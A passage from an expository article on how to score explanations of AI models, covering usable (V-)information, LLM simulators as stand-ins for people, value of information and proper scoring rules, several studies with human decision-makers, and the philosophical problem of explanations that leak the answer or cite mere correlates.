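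Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a *predictive family* 𝒱, which is a set of predictors that the observer is able to use. Each predictor *f* turns an input *x*, or no input at all (written ∅), into a probability forecast for *Y*. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest expected log loss that any member of the family achieves:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right],\qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\right].$$

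*Usable information*, or *V-information*, is the amount by which seeing the input lowers this loss.

If the family contains every possible predictor, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. Xu and colleagues also require that a predictor can always ignore its input and give the same forecast, which guarantees that V-information is never negative.

Suppose a fraud filter blocks a payment whenever the card and the shop come from different countries. There are only two countries, and all four combinations are equally common. The observer can use only predictors based on a weighted sum of the card's country and the shop's country. Knowing just one of the countries doesn't change the probability of a block, and no pair of weights predicts better than a constant forecast of 50%. The two countries therefore give this observer zero bits of V-information about the filter's decision, even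 though they fully determine it.

If an explainer adds the remark "the countries differ" or "the countries match", the observer can put all the weight on the remark and predict every decision. The V-information rises from zero to one bit. The Shannon information was already one bit, and by the *data processing inequality*, no computation on the payment's details could have increased it. Processing can increase V-information because it can put information into a form that the observer can use. An explanation can do this even if everything in it is already in the input.

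To score an explanation *Z* this way, a tester needs the information that it adds to the input. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version for such cases, which here is

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X,Z).$$

V-information is similar to the information gain in earlier sections, but it compares the family's best predictor without the explanation to its best predictor with it. A tester with a single simulator measures how the explanation changes that simulator's own forecasts. For example, a simulator who thought the chatbot refused half of all requests gained 0.531 bits from "I refuse one request in ten". That sentence contains no V-information for a family that includes every constant forecast, because the best member already forecasts 10% without it.

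A single simulator can also lose bits by relying on a misleading explanation, whereas the best member of a family would ignore it. The usable information can be negative only in individual cases, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out.

Estimating V-information requires training predictors, as Zhu and Rudzicz did when they compared one given explanations with one given noise. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate from a sample will probably be close to the true value if the sample is large and the family of predictors isn't too flexible. Their guarantee is weak for small tests. With 1,000 cases and forecasts clipped at 1%, the guarantee at 95% confidence allows an error of more than one bit, which is over twice the entropy of the chatbot's refusals. Actual errors may be much smaller.

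Research on agents with limited computing resources supports the same idea. According to *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), the standard theory seems to give no value to learning the first 20 digits of a combination, but they do have value when the effort of computing is counted. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) extends this to learning a better algorithm. Many explanations give the reader such an algorithm. For example, "The filter blocks payments when the countries differ" is a short procedure that a reader can apply to every later payment without further explanation.

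### A score for an explanation and an observer

Information gain therefore depends on both the explanation and the observer. More computing power never raises the log loss of the observer's best predictor, with or without the explanation, but it can increase or decrease the difference between the two losses. The remark about countries provides one bit to an observer who can only add up weights and zero bits to one who can compare two countries. In Mayne and colleagues' study, too, weaker simulators gained more accuracy than stronger ones.

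An explanation can also be more informative to an observer with more computing power. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, describe it perfectly but are almost useless to a person trying to predict it. An observer with unlimited computing power could run the model and predict every output that isn't random. That observer would learn more from the weights than from explanation A, while a person would learn more from A.

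A study should therefore report who or what the simulator was and what it saw before the explanation, because a score such as 0.2 bits depends on both.

### Simulators that solve the task themselves

When the observer is an LLM, its prior knowledge can matter more than anything in the explanation. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduces an automated test of explanations for text classifiers. An LLM simulator reads a description of the task, studies examples with the classifier's outputs, then predicts its outputs on new texts. Explanations can accompany the description and the examples but never the new texts, where they could give away the answer. Most of the explanations list *concepts*, which are patterns in the classifier's internal activity that the researchers describe with a few typical words. The main appeal of such a test is its low cost. Running 24,560 experimental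 settings with GPT-4o mini cost about $7.

Poché and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with six datasets, four open LLMs as simulators and three kinds of explanation: concepts, lists of influential words, and reasons that a small LLM wrote in prose. For three of the simulators, average accuracy was between about 64% and 68% with or without explanations. Concepts generally added one to three percentage points. Lists of words clearly helped only one simulator, and written reasons clearly helped none. The fourth simulator, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse on average with every kind of explanation.

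On average, the simulators gave 77% to 90% of the texts the same label in any two conditions, even when one condition included neither examples nor explanations. Telling the simulators to reproduce the classifier's output even where they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores.

The content of the concepts also seemed to make little difference. In one dataset, the classifier had to label short biographies as those of dentists, physicians or surgeons. One method for finding concepts gave "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as a sign that someone was a dentist, while another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as a sign that someone was not. Simulators predicted the classifier's labels equally well with either method, with an average accuracy of 71.2%.

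The *ConSim* protocol replaces class names with labels such as "Class_0" to deal with simulators that solve the task themselves. A simulator that recognizes a surgeon's biography still doesn't know which label to give. Explanations made a much larger difference with these anonymous labels, but Poché and colleagues show that a useless explanation can benefit from them too. Their *classes-as-concepts* baseline only names the class that the classifier predicted, so it explains the prediction "surgeon" with the concept "surgeon".

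When the simulators could see the class names, this baseline scored within 0.002 of no explanation. With anonymous labels, it came first, 0.022 ahead of the best real method and 0.138 ahead of no explanation. It reveals that Class_0 means "surgeon", so the simulators can classify the biographies as before. Hiding the class names in the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because words such as "operations" and "scalpel" would also reveal the class.

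Scoring the forecasts with log loss would not remove this advantage. A simulator who doesn't know what Class_0 stands for is uncertain about the output, and the baseline reduces that uncertainty. But the tester created the uncertainty by hiding the names, and nobody using the classifier would have it. Poché and colleagues recommend including the baseline in every test with anonymous labels, so that readers can see how much an explanation adds beyond the names.

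### Reading a small gain

A small gain can mean that the explanation contains little information that the simulator doesn't already have. It can also mean that the explanation is informative but the simulator doesn't use it, perhaps because classifying the text directly is easier than predicting how another model would classify it. Poché and colleagues think a problem with the test is more plausible than separate failures by three kinds of explanation, but they say their results can't rule out such failures.

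The dentist example fits both readings. The simulators may not have used the concepts. But any LLM can already infer that a biography with the word "teeth" probably belongs to a dentist, so even the sensible concept gave the simulators no new information. To predict the classifier better, they needed information about its errors, such as which dentists it labels as surgeons.

A tester can check whether a simulator uses explanations by giving it one that is certain to be informative, such as the description of a simple formula that Mills and colleagues gave GPT-4. If the simulator fails, a small gain from another explanation is little evidence of whether that explanation is informative. If it passes, as GPT-4 did, a small gain more likely means that the explanation is uninformative, though the simulator might still rely on its own knowledge when the task is familiar.

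Another option is to test the explanation on other observers. If one simulator reliably gains from an explanation, the explanation isn't empty, provided that the gain doesn't come from leaked answers or from correcting a bad starting forecast. A simulator's failure to gain is weaker evidence that the explanation is empty, because another simulator might succeed. Poché and colleagues' simulators had at most about 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models might use the same explanations better.

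The scoring method may also miss some effects of the explanations. Poché and colleagues recorded only the label each simulator chose, so the explanations could have shifted the simulators' probabilities in ways that log loss would capture but this score does not.

How much an explanation can add also depends on the test cases. A simulator that solves the task itself will match the explained model wherever the model is right, so an explanation can add little in those cases. Poché and colleagues recommend including many cases that the model gets wrong and using tasks that are new or difficult for the simulator. Half of their own cases were already model errors, but the simulators still barely changed their answers.

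### LLMs in place of people

Many testers use an LLM simulator to estimate how much an explanation would help a person. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a simulator for this purpose, with the same architecture as the explained model. Such a simulator can learn anything the explained model can, so it is a very different observer from a person who has a few minutes to read.

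LLMs agree well with people about what an explanation implies. Chen and colleagues asked people and GPT-4 which answer to a new question, if any, follows from an explanation. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked people and GPT-4 Turbo whether the points in an explanation appeared in a new input and in the model's response to it, in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. The table gives average agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

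| Study | Subject | Two people | A person and the LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | General knowledge | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Chen and colleagues | Choosing the better of two replies | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Limpijankit and colleagues | News summaries | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Limpijankit and colleagues | Medical suggestions | 0.74 | 0.65 |

The LLM agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, except on medical suggestions, where it did somewhat worse. The older GPT-3's agreement with people was only 0.34 on general knowledge and 0.06 on the choice between replies. But these tasks mainly test reading comprehension. To measure information gain, a tester also needs predictions made without an explanation, and those depend on what the simulator already knows or assumes about the model.

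Agreement was much lower when Hong and Roth asked people and an LLM to predict GPT-4's answers. The LLM matched people's yes/no predictions 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, when two coin tosses would match 50% of the time. (The LLM could decline to guess, which may have lowered these figures.)

An LLM could still be useful if it ranked explanations in the same order as people do. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, compare this to two thermometers that both give wrong readings but agree on which of two rooms is warmer. Let μ be people's average score with an explanation and ε the LLM's error, meaning its own average score minus μ. If people do better with explanation *i* than with *j*, the LLM is certain to rank them in the same order when

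$$|\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j|<|\mu_i-\mu_j|.$$

The errors can be large as long as they are similar. The order can still be correct when the errors aren't similar, if they happen to exaggerate the true difference. This seems to have happened in Hong and Roth's study, where both people and LLM simulators did better with explanations. People gained 2 points and the LLMs about 15 or 30, so the LLMs' errors with and without explanations differed by at least 13 points. The LLMs' gains would have been a poor basis for predicting the people's.

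Kenny and colleagues gave 14 LLMs adapted versions of five studies done with people. The average rank correlation between the LLMs' results and the people's was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One study taught people to predict whether a driver was over the alcohol limit. Participants were right 59.0% of the time after training without explanations, 61.4% with causal explanations and 63.6% with counterfactual ones. Eight of the 14 LLMs produced the same order of the three conditions on an artificial version of the task, though each had a one in six chance of doing so by luck.

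The average excludes a text-classification test that went badly. The LLMs already did so well without help that explanations had little room to improve their scores, and Kenny and colleagues moved the results to an appendix. Poché and colleagues studied this kind of task. Kenny and colleagues advise extra caution with such tasks and recommend LLMs mainly for comparing very different kinds of explanation, where people's scores are likely to differ widely.

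People's confidence may be the hardest thing for an LLM to imitate. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) had seven LLMs repeat a study in which people rated explanations, predicted an app's verdicts and stated how confident they were. The two best LLMs reproduced six of the study's nine statistical findings. All seven did best on the predictions and worst on confidence.

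This is a serious problem for information gain, which depends heavily on confidence. A well-calibrated LLM could gain bits from an explanation that makes people lose bits by making them overconfident, as may have happened to Hong and Roth's volunteers. Testers can use LLMs to narrow down a long list of explanations, but they need probability forecasts from people to measure how many bits people gain from the best ones.

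## The value of an explanation for a decision

People usually want to predict a model because something depends on what it does, but information gain doesn't measure those stakes. Explanation A scores 0.193 bits per request whether a refusal delays the user by a few seconds or loses them an important customer. To work out what A is worth to someone, a tester also needs to know what that person can do and how bad each mistake would be.

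A *decision problem* consists of the possible *states* of the world, the *actions* a person can choose, a *payoff* for every combination of action and state, and the *prior* probability of each state. Suppose a company lets the chatbot answer its customers. The state is whether the chatbot would refuse a request, and the prior probability of a refusal is 10%. An employee can let a request through, or check it first and handle it personally if the chatbot would refuse it. Checking has a payoff of −1 in either state. Letting a request through has a payoff of 0 if the chatbot answers it and −5 if the chatbot refuses.

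Without an explanation, checking a request costs 1 and leaving it unchecked costs 0.1 × 5 = 0.50 on average, so the employee should check nothing. With A, leaving a covered request unchecked would cost 0.45 × 5 = 2.25 on average, so the employee should check all 200 covered requests. The other 800 aren't worth checking, and 10 of them end in a refusal. The total cost for 1,000 requests is 200 + 10 × 5 = 250, which is 0.25 less per request than checking nothing. With B, the employee checks 20 requests and misses 80 refusals, so the total is 20 + 80 × 5 = 420 and the saving is 0.08 per request.

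This saving is the *value of information*. If *u*(*a*, *s*) is the payoff of action *a* in state *s*, with costs as negative payoffs, the value of an explanation *Z* is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a\mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid Z]\right]-\max_a\mathbb{E}[u(a,s)].$$

The value of an explanation is never negative for someone who uses information correctly, because they can always ignore the explanation. An explanation that identified every refusal in advance would save 0.40 per request, so A achieves about five eighths of the maximum saving.

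The idea comes from decision analysis, where Ronald Howard's 1966 paper on information value theory helped make it a standard tool. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* lists three ways of measuring it: the expected gain in money, the expected gain in utility, and the most a person should pay for the information. The three measures agree here if the company cares only about its average costs. The company should therefore use A only if reading and applying it costs less than 0.25 per request.

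### When the costs change

A check is worthwhile if the chance of a refusal exceeds 1 divided by the loss from an unchecked refusal. In the example, that threshold is 20%. If the loss is only 2, the threshold rises to 50%, and the employee no longer has reason to check the requests A covers.

| Cost of an unchecked refusal | Cost per request without an explanation | Saved by A | Saved by B |
|---|---|---|---|
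| 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Both explanations save the most when a refusal costs 10, because without an explanation, checking everything and checking nothing are equally good options. At 20, an employee without an explanation checks everything, and A saves money by identifying 800 requests to skip. At 100, even a 1.25% chance of a refusal justifies a check, so neither explanation changes what the employee does. A is the better explanation if an unchecked refusal costs between about 2.6 and 80 times as much as a check, and B is better if it costs between 1 and about 2.6 times as much.

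The first row necessarily gives the same numbers as the gain in accuracy. When an unchecked refusal has a loss of 2 and a check has a loss of 1, a needless check adds 1 to the lowest possible loss. A missed refusal also adds 1, because checking it would have reduced the loss only from 2 to 1. Minimizing the loss is then the same as maximizing the number of correct predictions, so accuracy is the value of information for a decision in which both errors are equally bad.

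Balanced accuracy corresponds to the row for 10, where a missed refusal wastes nine times as much as a needless check. The savings of 0.70 and 0.18 are proportional to the gains in balanced accuracy, 0.389 and 0.100.

### Every proper score is a mixture of decisions

Any decision problem can be turned into a score for probability forecasts. The tester takes a forecast, finds the action that would be best if the forecast were right, and records the payoff of that action once the state is known. This score is proper, because a simulator that reports its true belief gets the action with the highest expected payoff under that belief. The score is usually not strictly proper, because different forecasts can lead to the same action. In the checking problem with a threshold of 20%, forecasts of 21% and 99% both lead to a check, so they get the same score. Guo and colleagues use this construction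 to study how explanations affect people's beliefs as well as their actions.

*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) describes Alice, who doesn't yet know which decisions she will face. She will take an umbrella if the chance of rain exceeds 40%, but she may also have to decide whether to drive instead of walking, or whether to accept a bet at odds she hasn't seen. If any threshold might matter, any error in her forecast might lead to a wrong choice, and the average loss from those wrong choices is a strictly proper score.

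For the chatbot, let *t* be the threshold. Charge the simulator 1 − *t* for a refusal that it gave a probability of *t* or less, and *t* for an answered request whose chance of refusal it put above *t*. With a threshold of 20%, these charges are 0.8 and 0.2, the same four-to-one ratio as the costs of a missed refusal and a needless check. Now average the charges over all thresholds, with a weight *w*(*t*) for how much each one matters:

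$$\text{loss}(p,\text{refusal})=\int_p^1(1-t)\,w(t)\,dt,\qquad \text{loss}(p,\text{answer})=\int_0^p t\,w(t)\,dt.$$

Schervish proved in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that, under mild technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event has this form, and that every choice of weights gives a proper score. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces a more limited version to 1966. The paper also loosely compares the result to the Fourier transform, which breaks a complicated signal into simple waves.

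The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. With *w*(*t*) = 2, the two integrals are (1 − *p*)² and *p*², a calculation that *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) sets out in full. Log loss has the weight 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. The first integral is then

$$\int_p^1\frac{dt}{t}=\ln\frac{1}{p}.$$

Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checked this relation on a series of betting rounds, and the weighted costs matched the log score to four decimal places.

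A weighted sum of A's savings over all thresholds gives either its fall in Brier loss, 0.031, or its information gain, 0.193 bits, depending on the weights. The choice of weights matters for A because thresholds below 10% account for 20% of the fall in Brier loss but 39% of the information gain.

The two scores disagreed about explanation C because they weight decision thresholds differently. C picks out 500 requests that the chatbot never refuses. The refusal rate among the other 500 is 20%, so C can affect only decisions with thresholds below 20%. B is useful for thresholds from about 8% to 100%. Log loss puts enough weight on low thresholds to rank C above B, and the Brier score doesn't.

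Neither set of weights is likely to fit a real person exactly. Levinstein considers the chance that his house will burn down next year. Whether that chance is 1% or 0.01% affects how much he would pay for insurance, so log loss is a reasonable guide in that range. But whether it is one in a million or one in ten million would not affect anything he does, although log loss still gives weight to the tenfold difference.

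Some scores that don't look like decision problems also have hidden weights. One is the AUROC, the final score in surprisal scoring. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* reports that Hand showed the AUROC of a well-calibrated classifier to be a weighted mixture of decisions with different penalties for errors. The paper calls these weights undesirable.

### Better for every decision

By Blackwell's theorem, one explanation is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem exactly when the other is a garbling of it. For a yes-or-no output, comparing the two at every threshold is enough to check this, because every other decision problem is a mixture of threshold decisions.

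In the drug example, A covers requests that both name a drug and ask for a dose. A fuller explanation could also give the refusal rates for requests that only name a drug (8%), only ask for a dose (2%) or do neither (0%). Merging these three groups recovers A, so A is a garbling of the fuller explanation. If an unchecked refusal costs 5, the extra detail doesn't help, because even an 8% risk isn't worth a check. If it costs 20, the employee should also check the 100 requests that only name a drug, which lowers the cost per request from 0.40 with A to 0.34. The fuller explanation never does worse than A, whatever a refusal costs.

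A and B can't be ranked this way, since each is better at some costs. Their earlier results already implied this, because B scored better on accuracy and A on log loss. If one explanation were better for every decision, no proper score could rank it lower for an ideal user. Another score wouldn't settle which is better, because the answer depends on the costs. Blackwell's order also assumes that the user applies each explanation perfectly. An employee who finds four refusal rates confusing might well decide better with A.

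### Possible value and actual value

In many practical decisions, the uncertain state is a fact about the world, such as whether a patient is ill, and the decision-maker uses the model's output and explanation to help judge it. Guo and colleagues define three values for such cases, each measured in the units of the decision's payoff.

The *theoretic value* is how much an ideal user gains from seeing everything about a case instead of knowing only the prior. It doesn't depend on the explanation, because an explanation computed from the input and output adds nothing for an ideal user who already has both. This gain is therefore the most that better use of the case could achieve. If it is small, the problem is a poor test of any explanation.

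The *human-complementary value* is the part of this potential that people don't already capture without the explanation. Guo and colleagues calculate it by comparing what the ideal user achieves with the full case to what the ideal user achieves with only the people's decisions.

The *behavioural value* is the actual difference in people's average payoff when they receive the explanation. It can be negative.

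Suppose each unchecked refusal carries a loss of 5, and the employee checks every request that names a drug. The employee then makes 300 checks and misses 2 refusals, for an average loss of 0.31 per request. An ideal user who could read the requests would check only those that name a drug and ask for a dose, for an average loss of 0.25. The theoretic value is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25, and the human-complementary value is 0.31 − 0.25 = 0.06. If the employee reads A and stops checking half of the requests that only name a drug, the average loss falls to 0.28, so the behavioural value is 0.03. Because the employee's rule of thumb had left only 0.06 to gain, a tester who knew only the behavioural value might wrongly think A nearly useless.

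Guo and colleagues also calculate how much an ideal user could gain from the explanation alone. This separates explanations that directly convey the answer from those that can help only by improving how people use the case. Their example is a decision about whether to order a biopsy, based on chest X-rays and hospital records. Seeing the full case raised the ideal user's payoff by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the payoff available without it. Similar past cases, shown as explanations, were worth more on their own than LIME or SHAP, a method that divides the credit for an output among the input's features. But all the explanations were worth far less than 0.12. The "human" decisions came from a rule applied to radiologists' reports, so the example illustrates the method more than it tests the explanations.

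An ideal user's performance is hard to estimate when no two cases are alike. An ideal user who had seen every X-ray once would remember which patients were ill and score perfectly. Guo and colleagues therefore put similar cases into groups, estimate the probabilities on one part of the data, and reject any grouping that does noticeably worse on the rest. The resulting upper limit on performance depends on how well the grouping works.

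They then reanalysed two studies with real people, using accuracy as the payoff. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations, their judgments captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value. Highlighting the words that most influenced the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing two similar reviews raised it by 8. However, highlighting words at random raised it by 7, and the intervals for all three overlap. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than the information in the highlighted words, such as closer reading.

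In the other study, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Some of the explanations contained a good deal of information about the answer, but almost none that people's own judgments lacked. Consistent with this, the explanations changed accuracy by −2 to +1 points. Guo and colleagues argue that researchers could have predicted this result before the full study by testing a few people without explanations. They made this argument after the results were known, and a prediction made beforehand would be stronger evidence.

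### An audit with features from inside a model

The same method can test explanations of a model's internal parts. Guo and colleagues trained two small language models, one on toxic comments and one on non-toxic ones. An LLM, Qwen3-14B, took the place of a human auditor. It read a prompt and one model's continuation of it, then decided whether that model had toxic training data. The explanations described the one to five most important features that a sparse autoencoder had found for the prompt.

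Each of the first three features helped the ideal user, but later ones added almost nothing. With three features, the explanation alone came within about 4% of the theoretic value. The simulated auditor did much worse. One or two features didn't improve its accuracy, three improved it by 2 points, four by 3 and five by 4. The explanations contained most of the useful information, but the auditor extracted little of it. The fourth and fifth features still helped the auditor even though they added almost nothing for the ideal user, so some repetition may help a weak user.

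The comparison is somewhat unfair to the auditor. The ideal user knows how often each feature occurs with each model, but the auditor, Qwen3-14B, had no examples and was asked only whether the model was "toxic/harmful". A few labelled cases might have narrowed the gap. The ceiling may also be too low, because an explainer that inspects a model's internal activity can supply information that isn't in the input or the output.

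### Fraud analysts and dollars

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) measured behavioural value in money. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed online purchases, most of which a model had rated as borderline. They could approve a purchase, reject it or pass it to a senior colleague. About 15% of the purchases were fraudulent. The researchers counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the purchase's value, and a wrongly rejected purchase as a loss of 0.8 times its value. Under these assumptions, rejecting a purchase has a lower expected loss than approving it when the chance of fraud exceeds about 21%.

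The analysts reviewed 500 purchases in each condition. Revenue lost is the share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have earned.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Revenue lost | Seconds per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and the model's score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| The same, with TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
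| The same, with LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| The same, with random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| The same, with irrelevant features | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

The model's score raised the analysts' accuracy by almost six points but had no significant effect on lost revenue. It mainly reduced the number of legitimate purchases they rejected, and those mistakes were cheaper than missed frauds. The share of frauds they caught stayed at about 49%.

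Each of the three explanation methods listed the six most influential features, and none significantly improved accuracy or revenue. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the greatest loss of revenue, although these differences could be due to chance. Explanations also slowed the analysts down while making them more confident. They were sure of their decisions 24% of the time with the model's score alone and 27% to 36% with explanations, depending on the method.

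An earlier study with the same analysts had concluded that explanations improved their accuracy. That study used equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate purchases and ignored costs. The choice of score can't be the whole reason for the different conclusions, because Amarasinghe and colleagues found no benefit in accuracy either. In their own study, the analysts saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the comparisons.

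The analysts may have failed to use good explanations, or the explanations may have contained little useful information. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, investigated this by training algorithms to detect fraud from what the analysts had seen. The algorithms lost 7.1% to 10.3% of revenue with explanations and 9.7% without, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This suggests that the explanations added little usable information about fraud. But the evidence is weak because each algorithm learned from only 1,000 purchases and the margins of error were wide.

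### Explanations that read well

An explanation can read well without improving decisions. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations from lists of influential features. In an earlier study, similar explanations scored 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. The same two LLMs then acted as users and made 2,730 judgments across five tasks.

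The explanations did not clearly improve accuracy on any task. When the LLMs estimated how far off a forecast was, they were right 45% of the time without an explanation, 48% with the matching explanation and 46% with one written for a different week. Both kinds of explanation appeared to raise confidence by similar amounts. The intervals are wide enough to allow for modest gains in accuracy, and people might react differently from LLMs.

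The only clear effect of the explanations was to make the LLMs worse at catching unreliable forecasts. Lukassen and colleagues corrupted some of the model's inputs so that past consumption looked far too low in cold weeks and far too high in warm ones, then asked the LLMs whether each forecast was reliable. The LLMs caught 30% of the corrupted cases without explanations and only 15% with them. The share of normal cases they correctly accepted rose slightly with explanations, from 95.0% to 98.3%.

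Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the decision. If the small improvement is real and trusting a corrupted forecast is as harmful as rejecting a good one, the explanations do more good than harm as long as fewer than about 18% of inputs are corrupted. If trusting a corrupted forecast is ten times as harmful, that limit drops to about 2%.

### Unknown costs, other tasks and other purposes

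Testers seldom know the costs. The company might not know what a refusal costs it, and different companies would give different figures. But a rough range is often enough. For example, A is the better explanation whenever an unchecked refusal costs between 3 and 20 times as much as a check. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) suggests using such partial knowledge to set the weights of a proper score. That cost range corresponds to thresholds from 5% to 33%. With equal weight on those thresholds and none on the others, A's improvement is 3.5 times B's, compared with 1.9 times under the ordinary Brier score.

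Guo and colleagues propose calculating the lowest value over all thresholds when the costs are unclear. For A and B, this would be zero, because at some thresholds neither changes any decision. The calculation is more useful if the tester first rules out unrealistic costs. Switching to accuracy doesn't avoid the problem, because measuring accuracy amounts to using a threshold of 50%.

Results may also fail to carry over from one task to another. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, tested the same kinds of explanation on two tasks. One task was to judge whether a model's output would rise if a certain feature increased. The other was to judge whether the model's training data was flawed because missing ages had been filled in with the average age. Twenty people used each kind of explanation on each task, and the table shows how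 often they were right.

| Explanation | Effect of raising a feature | Fault in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 40.7% |
| LIME | 69.4% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 41.4% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 45.7% | 64.4% |

A GAM is a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, so people can inspect each effect on its own. LIME was the best choice for one question but did not clearly help with the other. This is because LIME estimates how the output changes as a feature changes, while SHAP estimates how much a feature contributed to the current output. A feature can contribute positively even if increasing it would lower the output.

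Chen, Johnson and colleagues had introduced a way to anticipate such reversals, which Martin and colleagues later applied to fraud. It involves training an algorithm for each task on the information that participants would see. With LIME, the algorithm answered the question about raising a feature correctly 99.7% of the time, compared with about 64% for SHAP and GAM. On the data fault, it reached 100% with SHAP and GAM and 76% with LIME. The algorithm scored far higher than people did, but its scores correctly predicted which explanations would help with which task. So a single score can't establish that an explanation is useful in general, and a tester can check the intended task before recruiting anyone.

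A deeper objection is that people want explanations for reasons other than making a decision. If a bank rejects a woman's loan application, she may want to know why even if she never intends to apply again. A scientist may want to understand a model without any particular use in mind. Levinstein's argument about Alice partly answers this objection. Knowledge is valuable before anyone knows what it is for, because it could improve many later decisions, and a proper score can represent the average value across those decisions.

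This answer won't satisfy someone who thinks that understanding has value even if it never affects a choice. They can still use the framework by treating the forecast as the action and its accuracy as the payoff. If the payoff is minus the log loss, the value of information for an ideal user equals the information gain. But that covers only beliefs about what the model will do. The rejected applicant may also want to know whether the bank treated her fairly, and she can't learn that from a correct forecast of the model's next decision.

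## Information that does not explain: leaked answers and mere correlates

A text can also let readers predict an output without giving any reasons for it. Suppose a chatbot answers a multiple-choice question and explains itself with "the answer is B". A reader can then predict the output perfectly but learns nothing about why the chatbot chose B. If the refusing chatbot explained every response with "I refused this request" or "I answered this request", the simulator's accuracy would rise from 0.90 to 1.00 and its log loss would fall from 0.469 bits to zero, which are the best possible scores. Explanation A saves only 0.193 bits, even though it identifies a kind of request that the chatbot tends to refuse.

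Accuracy and information gain both reward *leakage*, where an explanation gives away the model's answer, because they depend only on the simulator's forecasts and the model's outputs. For the same reason, they reward explanations that cite something merely correlated with the output. A falling barometer helps people predict a storm but doesn't cause it, so changing the barometer's reading wouldn't change the weather.

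### Barometers and storms

Philosophers of science faced the barometer problem when they tried to measure explanation in bits. James Greeno, in *Evaluation of statistical hypotheses using information transmitted* (1970), proposed judging a statistical theory by how much information its explaining variables *S* transmit about the variables *M* that it is supposed to explain:

$$I(S;M)=H(S)+H(M)-H(S,M).$$

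This is the mutual information between *S* and *M*. Greeno argued that a theory's overall explanatory power is easier to assess than its explanations of single events, if those are judged by the probabilities they give the events. If a theory gives a storm a 1.25% chance and the storm arrives, it is hard to say whether the theory explained the storm. The theory's average performance over a thousand days is much clearer.

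Suppose the air pressure drops on 200 days in a thousand. Storms follow on 45% of those days and 1.25% of the others, the same rates as refusals under explanation A, so the pressure transmits 0.193 bits about storms. A slightly unreliable barometer falls on 180 of the 200 days when the pressure drops and on 20 of the other 800. It transmits 0.146 bits, about three quarters as much as the pressure, although it plays no part in causing storms. The formula also treats *S* and *M* alike, so storms transmit as much information about the barometer as the barometer does about storms.

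Wesley Salmon commented on Greeno's work at the time and reprinted his paper in a 1971 book. He agreed that explanations should cite factors that change the probability of an event, but he did not think that every such factor explains the event. Shalizi, in *Distinctions That Make Differences to Chances*, describes the book as almost the first source for Salmon's idea of a *statistical relevance basis*. Such a basis divides cases into groups that differ in the probability of the event, with no relevant differences left inside any group.

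Salmon excluded the barometer with a rule about *screening off*. The pressure screens off the barometer from the storm if

$$P(\text{storm}\mid\text{pressure, barometer})=P(\text{storm}\mid\text{pressure}).$$

Once a forecaster knows the pressure, the barometer reading adds zero bits to the forecast. The pressure still adds information to the barometer reading, because barometers sometimes fail. This rule can separate the two only if someone has measured the pressure and the barometer sometimes fails. Salmon later concluded that statistical relevance is not enough and that an explanation has to describe causes.

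Other critics objected that Greeno's measure depends on how often the initial conditions occur. If the pressure dropped on 2% of days instead of 20%, but storms followed at the same rates as before, the measure would fall from 0.193 to 0.034 bits, even though the theory about pressure and storms would be no worse. Scoring AI explanations by information gain has the same weakness.

### Averaging over leaks

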